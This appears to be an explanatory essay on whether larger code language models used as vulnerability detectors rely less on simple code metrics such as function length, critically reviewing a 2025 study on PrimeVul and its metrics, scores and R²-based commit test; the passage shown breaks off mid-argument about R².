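# Do larger code models rely less on simple features? Model capacity and shortcut use in learned classifiers

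## Code classifiers, simple code features and model capacity

A vulnerability detector is a classifier that takes the source code of one function and outputs the probability that the function contains a security flaw. Most detectors in current research start from a language model already trained on large amounts of code, which researchers then train further on functions labeled vulnerable or safe. The models range from about a hundred million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to several billion.

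Such a detector can score well for the wrong reason. Long functions with many variables are vulnerable more often than short ones, so a detector that does little more than estimate length will beat guessing. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, found that simple counts of this kind explain a good part of how small detectors' outputs change when the code changes, but almost none of the change in two detectors of about 7 billion parameters. This one measurement is far from enough to show that the larger models analyse code more deeply.

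### From source code to a probability

A tokenizer first cuts the function's text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Transformer-based detectors mostly use byte pair encoding, according to *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025). This method keeps frequent strings whole and splits rare ones, so `for` stays one token while an unusual variable name may become four or five.

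The network then turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes each token's vector with those of other tokens, using weights that the network computes from the vectors. By the last layer, the vector for a variable name also carries information about the code around it.

Pretraining gives the network useful weights without vulnerability labels. To pretrain *UniXcoder*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2022) picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. They also trained it on other tasks, including predicting the next token from the earlier ones. The 7-billion-parameter models in this literature, CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2, were trained only on next-token prediction. *CodeBERT* (2020), an older model that appears in many comparisons,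 learned from code in six programming languages together with its documentation.

A classifier needs one vector for the whole function, called an embedding. Guo and colleagues average the token vectors; *PatchCon* (2026), a recent detector, instead takes the vector of a special token that stands for the whole input. A small network on top, the classification head, turns the embedding into a probability. Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, write the chain as a code element $x$ that becomes a vector $h$ and then a number $\hat{y}$ between 0 and 1. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one function with label $y$ (1 for vulnerable, 0 for safe) is

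$$-\left[\,y \log \hat{y} + (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y})\,\right].$$

This second round of training, called fine-tuning, uses the labelled functions and usually adjusts the pretrained weights along with the head. The loss is large when the detector gives a confident wrong answer, but it does not depend on the reason for the answer. A detector that outputs 0.9 because a bounds check is missing has the same loss as one that outputs 0.9 because the function is 800 tokens long.

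### Counting things in code

A code metric is a number that a fixed rule computes from source code. The classic examples are decades old: McCabe's cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a program, and Halstead's measures start from counts of operators and operands. This C function copies several strings into one buffer:

```c
int copy_rows(char *dst, char **rows, int n) {
    int total = 0;
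    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int len = strlen(rows[i]);
        for (int j = 0; j < len; j++) {
            dst[total] = rows[i][j];
            total++;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

The function has four local variables (`total`, `i`, `len` and `j`) and two loops, one inside the other, so its nesting depth is two. It is also vulnerable because it doesn't check that `dst` has room for the strings, so an attacker who controls `rows` can write past the end of the buffer. A repair would add a parameter `cap` for the size of `dst` and put `if (total >= cap) return -1;` at the top of the inner loop.

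| Metric | Vulnerable version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Local variables | 4 | 4 |
| Loops | 2 | 2 |
| Loop nesting depth | 2 | 2 |
| Parameters | 3 | 4 |
| Return statements | 1 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 4 |
| Lines | 11 | 12 |

The repair removes the flaw, and every count stays the same or increases. The function would also be safe, with nearly the same counts, if the inner loop added up character codes instead of writing to `dst`.

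Weissberg and colleagues assembled 23 such metrics. Each works on the syntax tree, the parsed structure of the code, in three steps. A filter selects certain elements, a map assigns each a number, and a reduction combines the numbers. To count loops, the filter selects every loop, the map assigns 1 to each, and the reduction adds them up. To measure nesting depth, the map assigns each loop its depth and the reduction takes the maximum. Twelve of the metrics measure complexity. The rest cover signs of poor design such as `goto` statements, memory operations such as pointer arithmetic, and the size and shape of the tree.

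Such crude counts predict vulnerability fairly well. The tool *LEOPARD* (2019) ranks functions by program metrics, without using knowledge of past vulnerabilities. Across 11 real projects, it flagged 20% of all functions, and these included 74.0% of the vulnerable ones; a random 20% would include about 20%. The counts probably work because a longer function gives its programmer more places to make a mistake, and because code that parses outside input or manages buffers tends to need many variables and branches. Deleting an unused variable from such a function would lower its variable count without making it safer.

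The metrics also correlate strongly with code size. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes earlier work on object-oriented programs in which most metrics were no longer associated with faults once the researchers controlled for class size. So when a detector's output rises with the number of local variables, it may be responding mostly to the size of the code.

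### Shortcuts and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. A single feature is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes the label true, while a core feature is tied to what does. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which exist only once a model relies on them.

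The standard image example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) reports that 95% of waterbirds in the training images appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. A classifier could therefore ignore the bird and do well. The bird's appearance is the core feature, and the background is the shortcut. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

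In code, function length is the best-documented candidate for a shortcut feature. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, sorted the training functions of PrimeVul, the main benchmark for vulnerability detection, into five groups by length. In the shortest group (up to 79 tokens), 0.27% of functions were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest (661 tokens or more). Ranking functions by length alone gave about the same AUROC, which measures how often a vulnerable function ranks above a safe one, as a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

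The correlation reverses within fix pairs, which contain the same function before and after its repair. Repairs mostly add code, as in the example above, and the safe version is longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. In all of those pairs, a detector that relied on length would rate the safe version as more likely to be vulnerable.

The strength of the correlation between function length and vulnerability depends on the dataset as well as on the software. Bian and colleagues compared the longest and shortest groups of functions in four datasets. The vulnerability rates of the two groups differed by a factor of about 34 in PrimeVul but only about 6 in BigVul, an older dataset. Both datasets contain real C and C++ code, so part of the gap presumably comes from how people selected and labelled the functions.

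Chakraborty and colleagues had found signs of the same problem in an earlier generation of detectors. The published precision of one detector, VulDeePecker, was 86.9%, meaning that 86.9% of its alarms were right. Its precision fell to 11.12% on real-world code and rose only to 17.68% after retraining on that code. Using explanation techniques, the team found that features unrelated to any flaw, including particular variable and function names, influenced the detectors' predictions.

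The designers of Waterbirds built the correlation into the dataset, so they know which feature is the shortcut. In code, length was identified as a shortcut because somebody checked it, and there may be other shortcuts that nobody has checked.

### Capacity and worst-group error

A model's capacity is how complex a function it can fit. Researchers usually approximate it by the number of parameters, although the length of training and penalties on large weights also limit what a model fits in practice. An overparameterized model is large enough to fit every training example, including mislabelled and exceptional ones. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for models larger than the size at which training error reaches zero.

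A shortcut does little damage to average error, the share of all test examples that the model gets wrong, because it works on most of them. The damage shows in subgroups. Combining label and background splits Waterbirds into four groups, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate among them:

$$\text{Err}_{\text{wg}} = \max_{g}\; \Pr\left(\text{prediction} \neq \text{label} \mid \text{group } g\right).$$

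In the 2019 Waterbirds experiments, a network with standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on new images on average, but 60.0% in the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but the way it fitted those exceptions did not carry over to new waterbirds on land. Researchers in this field loosely call this memorizing.

That result shows why training accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut in an overparameterized model. Two models may both fit the training set perfectly, one by using the bird's shape and the other by using the background and memorizing the exceptions. If the shortcut is function length, the groups to check are short vulnerable functions and long safe ones. The long safe functions include most of the repaired versions in fix pairs.

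### PrimeVul

Most detection results in this field come from PrimeVul, a dataset that Ding, Fu and colleagues built from four earlier collections of C and C++ code (*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, 2024). The earlier collections drew on commits (recorded changes to a project) that fixed a security flaw, and every function changed in such a commit was labelled vulnerable. Programmers often tidy nearby code in the same commit, so many of these labels were wrong. In BigVul, one of the four collections, only 25% of the vulnerable labels were correct when checked by hand.

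Ding and colleagues labeled a function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed, or if the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. In samples of 50 functions, they judged 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second to be correct. A large enough model can also memorize the remaining incorrect labels.

The original release of PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions, a ratio of roughly one to 33. Weissberg and colleagues report 224,533 functions, of which 6,062 are vulnerable. The difference probably comes from a later release. According to the code repository, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), that release includes only vulnerabilities whose background information the maintainers could retrieve.

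PrimeVul splits its functions by commit date, with the oldest 80% used for training, the next 10% for validation and the newest 10% for testing. Functions from the same commit always stay together. A random split can put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, vulnerable version in the test set, but a detector in real use could not be trained on repairs that had not yet been written. PrimeVul also contains 5,480 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions whose two versions share at least 80% of their text.

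Input length limits affect many results on this data. Small models such as CodeBERT take in only the first 510 tokens of a function. Bian and colleagues found that in vulnerable training functions longer than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the repairs lie entirely beyond those 510 tokens. When the repair lies beyond the limit, the model's input may not contain the core feature, but it still shows that the function fills the whole window.

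### Scores when few functions are vulnerable

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 functions, of which 30 are vulnerable, about the proportion in PrimeVul.

| | Detector raises an alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Safe | 18 | 952 | 970 |

The detector's accuracy is 95.8% (958 out of 1,000). A detector that never flagged anything would reach 97%. Real models can also score below this baseline. Ding and colleagues measured 96.86% accuracy for a fine-tuned UniXcoder on a test set where flagging nothing would score 97.3%.

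Precision here is 6 of 24 alarms, or 25%. Recall, the share of vulnerable functions that the detector catches, is 6 of 30, or 20%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.20}{0.25 + 0.20} \approx 0.22,$$

which stays low unless both are reasonably high. UniXcoder's F1 in the same test was 21.43%, so the table is a fair picture of what a good score on PrimeVul amounts to.

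Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on the two classes. In the table, these rates are 20% for vulnerable functions and 98.1% for safe ones, so the balanced accuracy is 59.1%. A detector that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

All of these scores depend on the threshold, the probability above which the detector raises an alarm. The area under the precision-recall curve does not depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots precision against recall across the whole range of thresholds. Random predictions give an area close to the share of vulnerable functions, and Weissberg and colleagues measured an area of 2.33% for random predictions on PrimeVul. An area of 13% is therefore more than five times chance, even though it looks poor.

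F1 scores are also not comparable across datasets with different proportions of vulnerable functions, and on balanced datasets a higher F1 may only mean that a model flags more functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, consider a detector that flags each function with probability $p$ without looking at it. On a set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, its precision is one half and its recall is $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+2p)$, which reaches 0.67 when it flags everything. On PrimeVul's test set, the same detector would get about 0.05. Over 42 combinations of model and benchmark, they found a rank correlation of 0.86 between F1 and how often a model flagged both versions of a fix pair.

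These scores also can't distinguish a detector that finds missing bounds checks from one that estimates code length if both are right equally often. One way to tell them apart is to change the code, recompute its metrics and see how closely the detector's output follows them. That test needs a list of features chosen in advance, and a list of 23 counts covers only what its designers thought of. A larger model whose output depends little on the measured features may therefore still rely on simple features that nobody measured.

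## The study that found no measurable dependence in two 7-billion-parameter models

Weissberg and colleagues, at the BIFOLD institute and the Technical University of Berlin, ran this test and three weaker ones on five fine-tuned detectors. All five passed the weaker tests. The team posted the study in September 2025 and presented it in April 2026 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. They wanted to know how much ten years of machine learning had added to a minimal baseline. They were not studying model size, and the contrast between small and large models appeared only in the last experiment.

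### The 23 metrics

Every metric in the study has the form

$$\mu(t) = (R \circ M \circ F)(t),$$

where $t$ is the function's syntax tree, $F$ the filter, $M$ the map and $R$ the reduction. Take the count of magic numbers, which is what programmers call unexplained constants in code. $F$ selects every number written out in the function. $M$ assigns 0 to the values −1, 0 and 1, and assigns 1 to anything else. $R$ adds up the results. The function `copy_rows` above contains three written-out numbers, all of them zero, so its count is 0. Adding the line `char buf[256];` would raise the count to 1.

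The same line would also raise the number of local variables from 4 to 5 and add several nodes to the tree. Almost no edit changes only one metric, which causes a problem in the last of the four tests.

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Signs of poor design (5) | magic numbers; `goto` statements; function pointers; calls whose return value goes unused; `if` without `else` |
| Complexity (12) | cyclomatic complexity; loops; nested loops; deepest loop nesting; parameters; nested control structures; deepest nesting of control structures; most control structures inside a single one; return statements; type casts; local variables; most operands in one expression |
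| Memory (3) | heap allocations; pointer dereferences; pointer arithmetic |
| Syntax tree (3) | nodes; height; average number of children per node |

Some of the metrics are less precise than their names suggest. The metric for local variables counts declarations, so `int i, j;` adds one, not two. The metric for heap allocations counts uses of `new` and calls to any function with "alloc" in its name. The number of tree nodes is a very close substitute for length in tokens, which is not on the list.

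To turn the metrics into a detector, the team represented each function as a vector of 23 numbers and used an automated machine learning framework to search over fifteen standard model types, including random forests, support vector machines and logistic regression. The framework tuned their settings and combined several into an ensemble. It had ten minutes and four processor cores for the search. The finished ensemble has 6.78 million parameters, which is a lot for 23 inputs but only about 5% as many as the smallest language model in the comparison.

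### Scores on PrimeVul

UniXcoder, PDBERT and LineVul, three of the five language models, have 125 million parameters each and use an architecture in which every token's vector can draw on the code before and after it. CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2 have about 7 billion parameters and use an architecture in which a token's vector draws only on earlier tokens. They also accept much longer inputs, up to 16,384 tokens for StarCoder 2, according to *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025). Because all the small models have one architecture and all the large models have the other, any difference between the two groups might come from something other than size.

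The team trained each model on PrimeVul for ten epochs (passes through the training data), kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation set, and repeated the procedure ten times. The table gives averages in percent with 90% confidence intervals.

| Detector | Parameters | F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.69 ± 1.43 | 13.32 ± 1.22 | 67.23 ± 2.38 |
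| 23 metrics | 6.78 million | 20.32 ± 0.59 | 13.80 ± 0.82 | 62.22 ± 0.64 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.50 ± 1.17 | 13.38 ± 0.68 | 69.19 ± 1.86 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.69 billion | 18.57 ± 0.54 | 13.22 ± 0.30 | 63.23 ± 1.19 |
| LineVul | 125 million | 18.48 ± 1.23 | 11.68 ± 0.82 | 68.36 ± 2.06 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.17 billion | 17.09 ± 0.41 | 12.46 ± 0.40 | 72.25 ± 1.41 |
| Random guessing | – | 4.42 ± 0.19 | 2.33 ± 0.01 | 50.15 ± 0.45 |

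The metric classifier matches UniXcoder on F1 and scores higher than both large models. Ding and colleagues had earlier trained the same two large models for four epochs and also found that they scored below UniXcoder, with an F1 of 19.61% for CodeGen 2.5 and 18.05% for StarCoder 2. The large models' low rank is therefore probably not due to how this team trained them.

Balanced accuracy gives nearly the opposite ranking, with StarCoder 2 first and the metric classifier last. If 2.33% of the test functions are vulnerable, as the random baseline suggests, StarCoder 2's F1 and balanced accuracy fit a detector that catches about 57% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags about 12% of the safe ones. The metric classifier's scores fit a detector that catches about 28% and wrongly flags about 3.5%. F1 penalizes StarCoder 2 for its false alarms because safe functions are so much more common.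 The claim that counting things does as well as a language model therefore holds for F1 and for the area under the precision-recall curve, but not for balanced accuracy.

Weissberg and colleagues also tested other kinds of detector. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, on a sample of 2,000 functions, and the models reached F1 scores of 5.80% and 5.31%, hardly better than guessing. The better of two graph neural networks, which work on a graph of the program's structure, reached 17.8%. Two conventional tools that scan code for known bad patterns reached at most 14.2%.

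A classifier that received only the number of local variables achieved over 90% of the F1 of one that received all 23 metrics. Its F1 was therefore above 18.2%, higher than StarCoder 2's. Seven other metrics, including the number of tree nodes, each reached more than 75% of the combined score when used alone. Leaving out any single metric made no significant difference.

The team concludes from this that the performance doesn't depend on a few metrics that happened to work well. That seems right, but the redundancy is also consistent with the strong correlation between most metrics and code size, since a classifier that loses one count can estimate size from the others.

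### Three tests that every model passed

Two detectors can get the same score in different ways. Weissberg and colleagues suspected that the language models rely on properties equivalent, though not necessarily identical, to the metrics. They derived four conditions that would have to hold if this were true and tested them in turn.

A model can use the number of local variables only if that information reaches the classification head. To check whether it does, the team took the embedding from each fine-tuned model and fitted a linear regression to predict each metric from it. They predicted the logarithm of the metric because raw counts have a long tail of very large values, which a linear fit handles badly. They computed the metrics only over the part of the function that fits into the model's input window. They fitted the regressions on PrimeVul's training functions and evaluated them on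 the newer test functions.

Most metrics were easy to recover. The regression did best on the number of tree nodes, explaining 91% of the variance for UniXcoder, 86% for PDBERT and 80% for CodeGen 2.5. It also recovered some of the less obvious counts well, such as pointer arithmetic.

This shows that the embedding contains information about a function's size, but a classification head can leave much of an embedding's information unused. A network that has processed an entire function would probably encode its rough size whether or not size mattered for the task.

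The team next tested whether adding the metrics would help, as it should if they contained useful information that the language models lacked. They attached the 23 metrics to each embedding, retrained the classification heads and compared the F1 scores over ten runs. The average difference was below 0.14 percentage points, less than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

Adding the metrics does not improve the models, but this is almost what one would expect from the regressions. If the embedding already contains the metrics, supplying them again gives the head no new information, and its F1 should stay the same whether it relies on them heavily or not at all. An improvement in F1 would have been much more informative.

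The team then correlated each metric with each model's predictions on PrimeVul. All five models' predictions correlated with the metrics, and the correlations were stronger for metrics that the regressions recovered well. Only the number of function parameters correlated negatively, so the models tended to rate functions with more parameters as safer.

The difficulty here is that the metrics correlate with the true labels in the dataset, since larger functions are vulnerable more often. Any detector that does better than chance, even a perfect one, will tend to show the same correlation. If a security expert read every PrimeVul function line by line and labeled them all correctly, the expert's answers would correlate with the number of local variables exactly as strongly as the true labels do, even though the expert never counted variables.

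The team's hypothesis requires all three conditions, so if the models had failed any of them, that would have counted against it. The 7-billion-parameter models met all three, but this is weak evidence that they rely on simple features, because a model that analysed the code properly could meet them too.

### Comparing changes in code with changes in output

The fourth test uses changes to the code. For each function in PrimeVul, Weissberg and colleagues retrieved the commits before and after it from the project's Git repository and applied those edits to get other real versions of the function. They preferred this to making artificial edits, which could produce code unlike anything in the training data.

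For each edit $c$ they computed two things. One is $\Delta y_c$, the change in the detector's output. The other is $\Delta\mu_c$, a list of 23 numbers that gives the change in every metric. A linear regression then combines the 23 changes into a single prediction $\Delta s_c$ of how much the output should have moved. The coefficient of determination compares these predictions with the real changes:

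$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E}{V}, \qquad E = \sum_c (\Delta s_c - \Delta y_c)^2, \qquad V = \sum_c (\Delta y_c - m)^2.$$

Here $m$ is the average change in output over all edits, $E$ measures the regression's error, and $V$ measures how much the changes vary. The value of $R^2$ is 1 if the metrics predict every change exactly and 0 if they predict no better than $m$ does.

A made-up example with one metric and four edits shows the arithmetic:

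| Change in local variables | Change in output ($\Delta y$) | Predicted change ($\Delta s$) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| +1 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| −1 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| −3 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

The best-fitting line adds 0.02 to the output for each extra variable. Every prediction is off by 0.02, so $E$ is 4 × 0.0004 = 0.0016. The average change in output is zero, so $V$ is 0.0064 + 0 + 0.0016 + 0.0016 = 0.0096. $R^2$ is therefore about 0.83.

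Suppose another detector's output changed by +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 on the same four edits. The best line is flat, so it predicts zero change for every edit, and $R^2$ is 0. This detector's output changed about as much as the other's, but not in proportion to the number of variables.

The real values were 0.42 for UniXcoder, 0.38 for PDBERT, 0.25 for LineVul, and close to 0 for CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

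An $R^2$ of 0.42 is high for such crude inputs. When a programmer edits a function, the changes in just 23 counts explain 42% of the variance in how UniXcoder's output changes, though more than half remains unexplained. The team describes the metrics as accounting for between 20% and 40% of the information in the small models' predictions, but this is imprecise, because the figures are shares of the variance in output changes between versions of a function. They expect the true dependence to be stronger because a linear regression can miss more complicated relationships.

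Among the small models, $R^2$ rises with F1. UniXcoder is highest on both, followed by PDBERT and then LineVul. The team sees this as support for the hypothesis, because the best detector depends most on the metrics. But three models are weak evidence for a pattern, and CodeGen 2.5 doesn't fit it. Its F1 is within 0.1 points of LineVul's, but its $R^2$ is near 0, compared with 0.25 for LineVul. A detector can evidently score as well as LineVul without its output following the 23 metrics.

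The large models failed only the last condition. Their embeddings contain the metrics, adding the metrics doesn't help them, and their predictions correlate with the metrics across different functions. But when one function changes, the change in its metrics barely predicts the change in the models' output. Weissberg and colleagues think these models more likely use simple features outside the 23 metrics than analyse code more deeply.

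### Commits as interventions

The team presents the fourth test as causal and compares it to dose-response studies in medicine, where if people who smoke more also get more lung cancer, smoking is more likely to be the cause. The test shares a weakness with those studies, because a commit that adds more variables may also differ from other commits in what it does to the program, just as people who smoke more may differ from other people in many ways.

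Causal experiments work best when the experimenter changes one thing. *Interventional Experiment Design for Causal Structure Learning* (2019) defines a hard intervention as one that removes every other influence on a variable and forces a new value on it. In that paper's setup, each intervention may affect only one variable. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) calls interventions that affect several variables "fat-hand interventions". Commits belong in this group because, as Weissberg and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can change one metric and leave the rest of the code as it was.

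Commits change the meaning of the code, which is a more serious problem than their changing several metrics at once. If they changed only the metrics, we could still say that a detector depends on counts, and not knowing which count would hardly matter for the question here.

The repair of `copy_rows` is an example, since it removes the vulnerability and also raises several counts, including the number of parameters. Suppose a detector's output falls from 0.9 to 0.4 after the repair. The detector may have responded to the new bounds check, or it may have learned that functions with more parameters tend to be safe, which is the direction of the correlation in all five models. If many commits added both a check and a parameter, the regression would fit both kinds of detector equally well, and both would appear to depend on the metrics.

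Some of these edits are repairs. PrimeVul takes its vulnerable functions from just before a security fix, so the next commit to such a function should normally be that fix. But fewer than 3% of the functions are vulnerable, so repairs can only be a small share of all edits. Most commits do something else, such as adding a feature or tidying up, and these also change both the counts and the behaviour of the code.

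Weissberg and colleagues discuss two ways in which hidden variables, meaning influences other than the 23 metrics, could distort their result. One is that a commit may change what the code does without affecting any metric. For example, replacing `<=` with `<` in a loop condition can fix a buffer overflow but leaves all 23 metrics unchanged. If the detector's output changes, the regression cannot account for it and $R^2$ falls. The team says their evaluation probably underestimates the influence of metrics in such cases. Whether it does depends on why the output changed. If the detector responded to another simple feature that nobody counted, the test has missed a dependence on simple features. If it recognised the corrected bound, the lower $R^2$ is accurate.

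The other possibility is a hidden variable that affects both the metrics and the output, as the bounds check does in `copy_rows`. In that case, as the team says, the evaluation overestimates the influence of the metrics. This makes it hard to accept the team's claim in the same discussion that the results are a lower bound on what code metrics can explain. Adding more metrics to the regression could only raise the explained share, but some of that share may come from changes in meaning that happen to accompany changes in the counts, so it isn't a lower bound on how much a detector depends on counting.

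*Why AI-based vulnerability detection isn’t as advanced as we thought…*, BIFOLD's account of the conference talk, quotes Felix Weissberg on "strong indicators of causality" for some of the models. That is a fairer description than the "causal effect" in the paper's abstract.

The confounding weakens the positive results more than the results near zero. Part of UniXcoder's 0.42 may come from changes in meaning, and the experiment cannot determine how much. Confounding could hide a dependence in the large models only if two influences cancelled out. This could happen in a single repair if a detector responded to both size and flaws. The added code would raise its output and the removal of the flaw would lower it, so the output might barely change. But the two influences would have to balance over a large and mixed collection of commits, in two separately trained models, which seems unlikely.

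Edits that preserve the program's behaviour, such as adding an unused variable or splitting one declaration into two, would reduce the confounding. A change in what the program does could then not explain a change in the model's output. But these edits can produce the artificial code that the team wanted to avoid, since programmers rarely write variables they don't use.

### The age and size of the models

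LineVul and UniXcoder date from 2022, and PDBERT from 2024. *CodeGen2.5* (Nijkamp and Hayashi, 2023) announced the older of the two large models in July 2023, and *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the newer one in February 2024. Seven billion parameters is large only compared with 125 million. Nijkamp and Hayashi advertised CodeGen2.5 as a small model that could match code generators with more than 15 billion parameters.

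StarCoder 2 also comes in versions with 3 billion and 15 billion parameters. Running the commit test on all three versions would have shown whether $R^2$ falls with size when the architecture stays the same. Instead, the study compared three small models with two large ones that differ from them in several other ways, and it tested no models between 125 million and 6.69 billion parameters.

None of the five models is at the current frontier, and the GPT models were used only in the comparison of scores. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence up to late 2026, found that by October 2025 AI agents could discover, confirm and patch vulnerabilities in real software without human help. Such agents can search a whole codebase and produce an input that triggers the flaw, whereas the detectors that Weissberg and colleagues tested read one function and output one number.

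## Two explanations for the result, and a third possibility in the measurement

Weissberg and colleagues think the large models' near-zero R² is more likely due to simple features that weren't measured than to deeper analysis by the models, mainly because these models don't detect vulnerabilities better. They also cite a study of the features inside language models, which they read as showing that higher-dimensional models have more specific features.

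Both explanations could be partly true of the same model. Taken separately, they make different predictions:

| Evidence | If the large models analyse code more deeply | If they use other simple features |
|---|---|---|
| Detection scores | Higher than the small models' scores, especially among functions of similar length | About the same |
| Edits that keep the program's behaviour | Output barely moves, whatever the edit | Output ignores added variables but moves when an edit touches the feature in use, such as names |
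| Fix pairs | The vulnerable version usually gets the higher output | Close to half of the pairs come out right, or fewer if the feature grows when code is added |
| Internal features | Some respond to a missing check in code written in many different ways | Most respond to particular words, calls or layouts |

Small detectors do badly on fix pairs. Bian and colleagues measured the percentage of pairs in which the detector gives the vulnerable version the higher probability of being vulnerable, counting ties as half. CodeBERT, UniXcoder and two similar models all scored below 50% on PrimeVul's test pairs. On pairs where the repair lengthened the function by more than 15%, CodeBERT scored only 25.8%. A large model that analysed the code would have to score much higher.

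A good result on fix pairs would still leave some doubt, because a detector can rank a pair like `copy_rows` correctly by counting parameters or return statements. Failing to find a vulnerability signal inside the model proves little. *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026) explains that a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors) recovers the signal only if the model has organised it along a single direction.

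### The argument from detection scores

The team's case for unmeasured simple features is that more sophisticated analysis should significantly improve detection, and the large models did not detect better. StarCoder 2's results seem to contradict this, since its balanced accuracy was five points higher than UniXcoder's, despite its low F1.

Both scores depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. To compare detectors at different thresholds, suppose that each detector's scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for safe functions and one for vulnerable ones. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate, worked out from F1 and balanced accuracy as before, then fix the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, and moving the threshold doesn't change this distance. These are estimates from the published averages:

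| Detector | Vulnerable functions caught | Safe functions flagged | Distance between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 2 | 57% | 12% | 1.34 |
| PDBERT | 46% | 8% | 1.32 |
| UniXcoder | 40% | 6% | 1.31 |
| LineVul | 45% | 8% | 1.27 |
| 23 metrics | 28% | 3.5% | 1.23 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 31% | 5% | 1.17 |

StarCoder 2 and UniXcoder separate the two classes about equally well, and their confidence intervals for the area under the precision-recall curve overlap. If UniXcoder's threshold were low enough to flag 12% of the safe functions, the model would catch about 56% of the vulnerable ones, and its F1 would fall to about 17%, the same as StarCoder 2's. So StarCoder 2's high balanced accuracy and low F1 are probably both due to its threshold.

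The study's appendix gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between a detector's yes-or-no answers and the labels. StarCoder 2 scores 19.73%, between PDBERT and LineVul. CodeGen 2.5 scores 17.07%, the lowest of the trained detectors and below the one that uses the 23 metrics. The team is right that the large models detect no better than the smaller ones, but StarCoder 2 doesn't detect worse either, despite its lower F1.

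The other half of the argument, that deeper analysis would have raised the scores, is weaker, because a detector can analyse code and still get it wrong. GPT-4o hardly beat guessing on this benchmark, but few people would conclude that it analyses code less deeply than a classifier that uses 23 counts. The scores also have limited room to improve, since many labels cannot be decided from one function alone.

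F1 is also a poor guide to whether a detector can tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Cichoń and Dmitruk found a rank correlation of only 0.16 (interval −0.16 to 0.46) between F1 and the share of such pairs in which both functions were classified correctly. Their benchmarks contain equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions and PrimeVul does not, so the figure may not apply exactly to PrimeVul.

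The training settings could also have held the large models back. Weissberg and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch settings for all five language models, and settings that suit a model with 125 million parameters may not suit one with 7 billion.

The detection scores therefore make it unlikely that the large models analyse code both deeply and successfully. But the scores don't help much in deciding whether the models analyse code deeply but unsuccessfully, or rely on simple features that were not measured.

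### A low R² with an unchanged response

Both explanations assume that the large models respond less to the metrics than the small models do, but the commit test doesn't establish this. The problem follows from the definition of R², and Weissberg and colleagues don't discuss it.

R² is a share of variance. Shalizi (2015), in *Lecture 10*, part of a regression course at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the formula for a regression with one input $X$, slope $\beta$ and noise variance $\sigma^2$:

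$$R^2 = \frac{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X) + \sigma^2}.$$

The slope measures sensitivity, which is how far the output moves when the input changes by one unit. R² also depends on how much the output moves for other reasons. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* shows this with a simulation that keeps the slope at 1.2 while raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.5 to 20. By Shalizi's formula, R² falls from about 0.98 to about 0.02, although the output is just as sensitive to the input.

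The same could have happened in the commit test. Here are invented variances for the output changes of two detectors, on the assumption that the metrics and the other causes are uncorrelated:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from changes in the metrics | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| Variance from everything else | 0.0055 | 0.0760 |
| Total variance | 0.0095 | 0.0800 |
| R² | 0.42 | 0.05 |

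Changes in the metrics typically move each model's output by about 0.06, the square root of 0.0040. If a programmer adds five local variables, the resulting change in the metrics shifts both outputs by the same amount. The large model's output also changes a lot for other reasons, so its typical total change is 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the small model.

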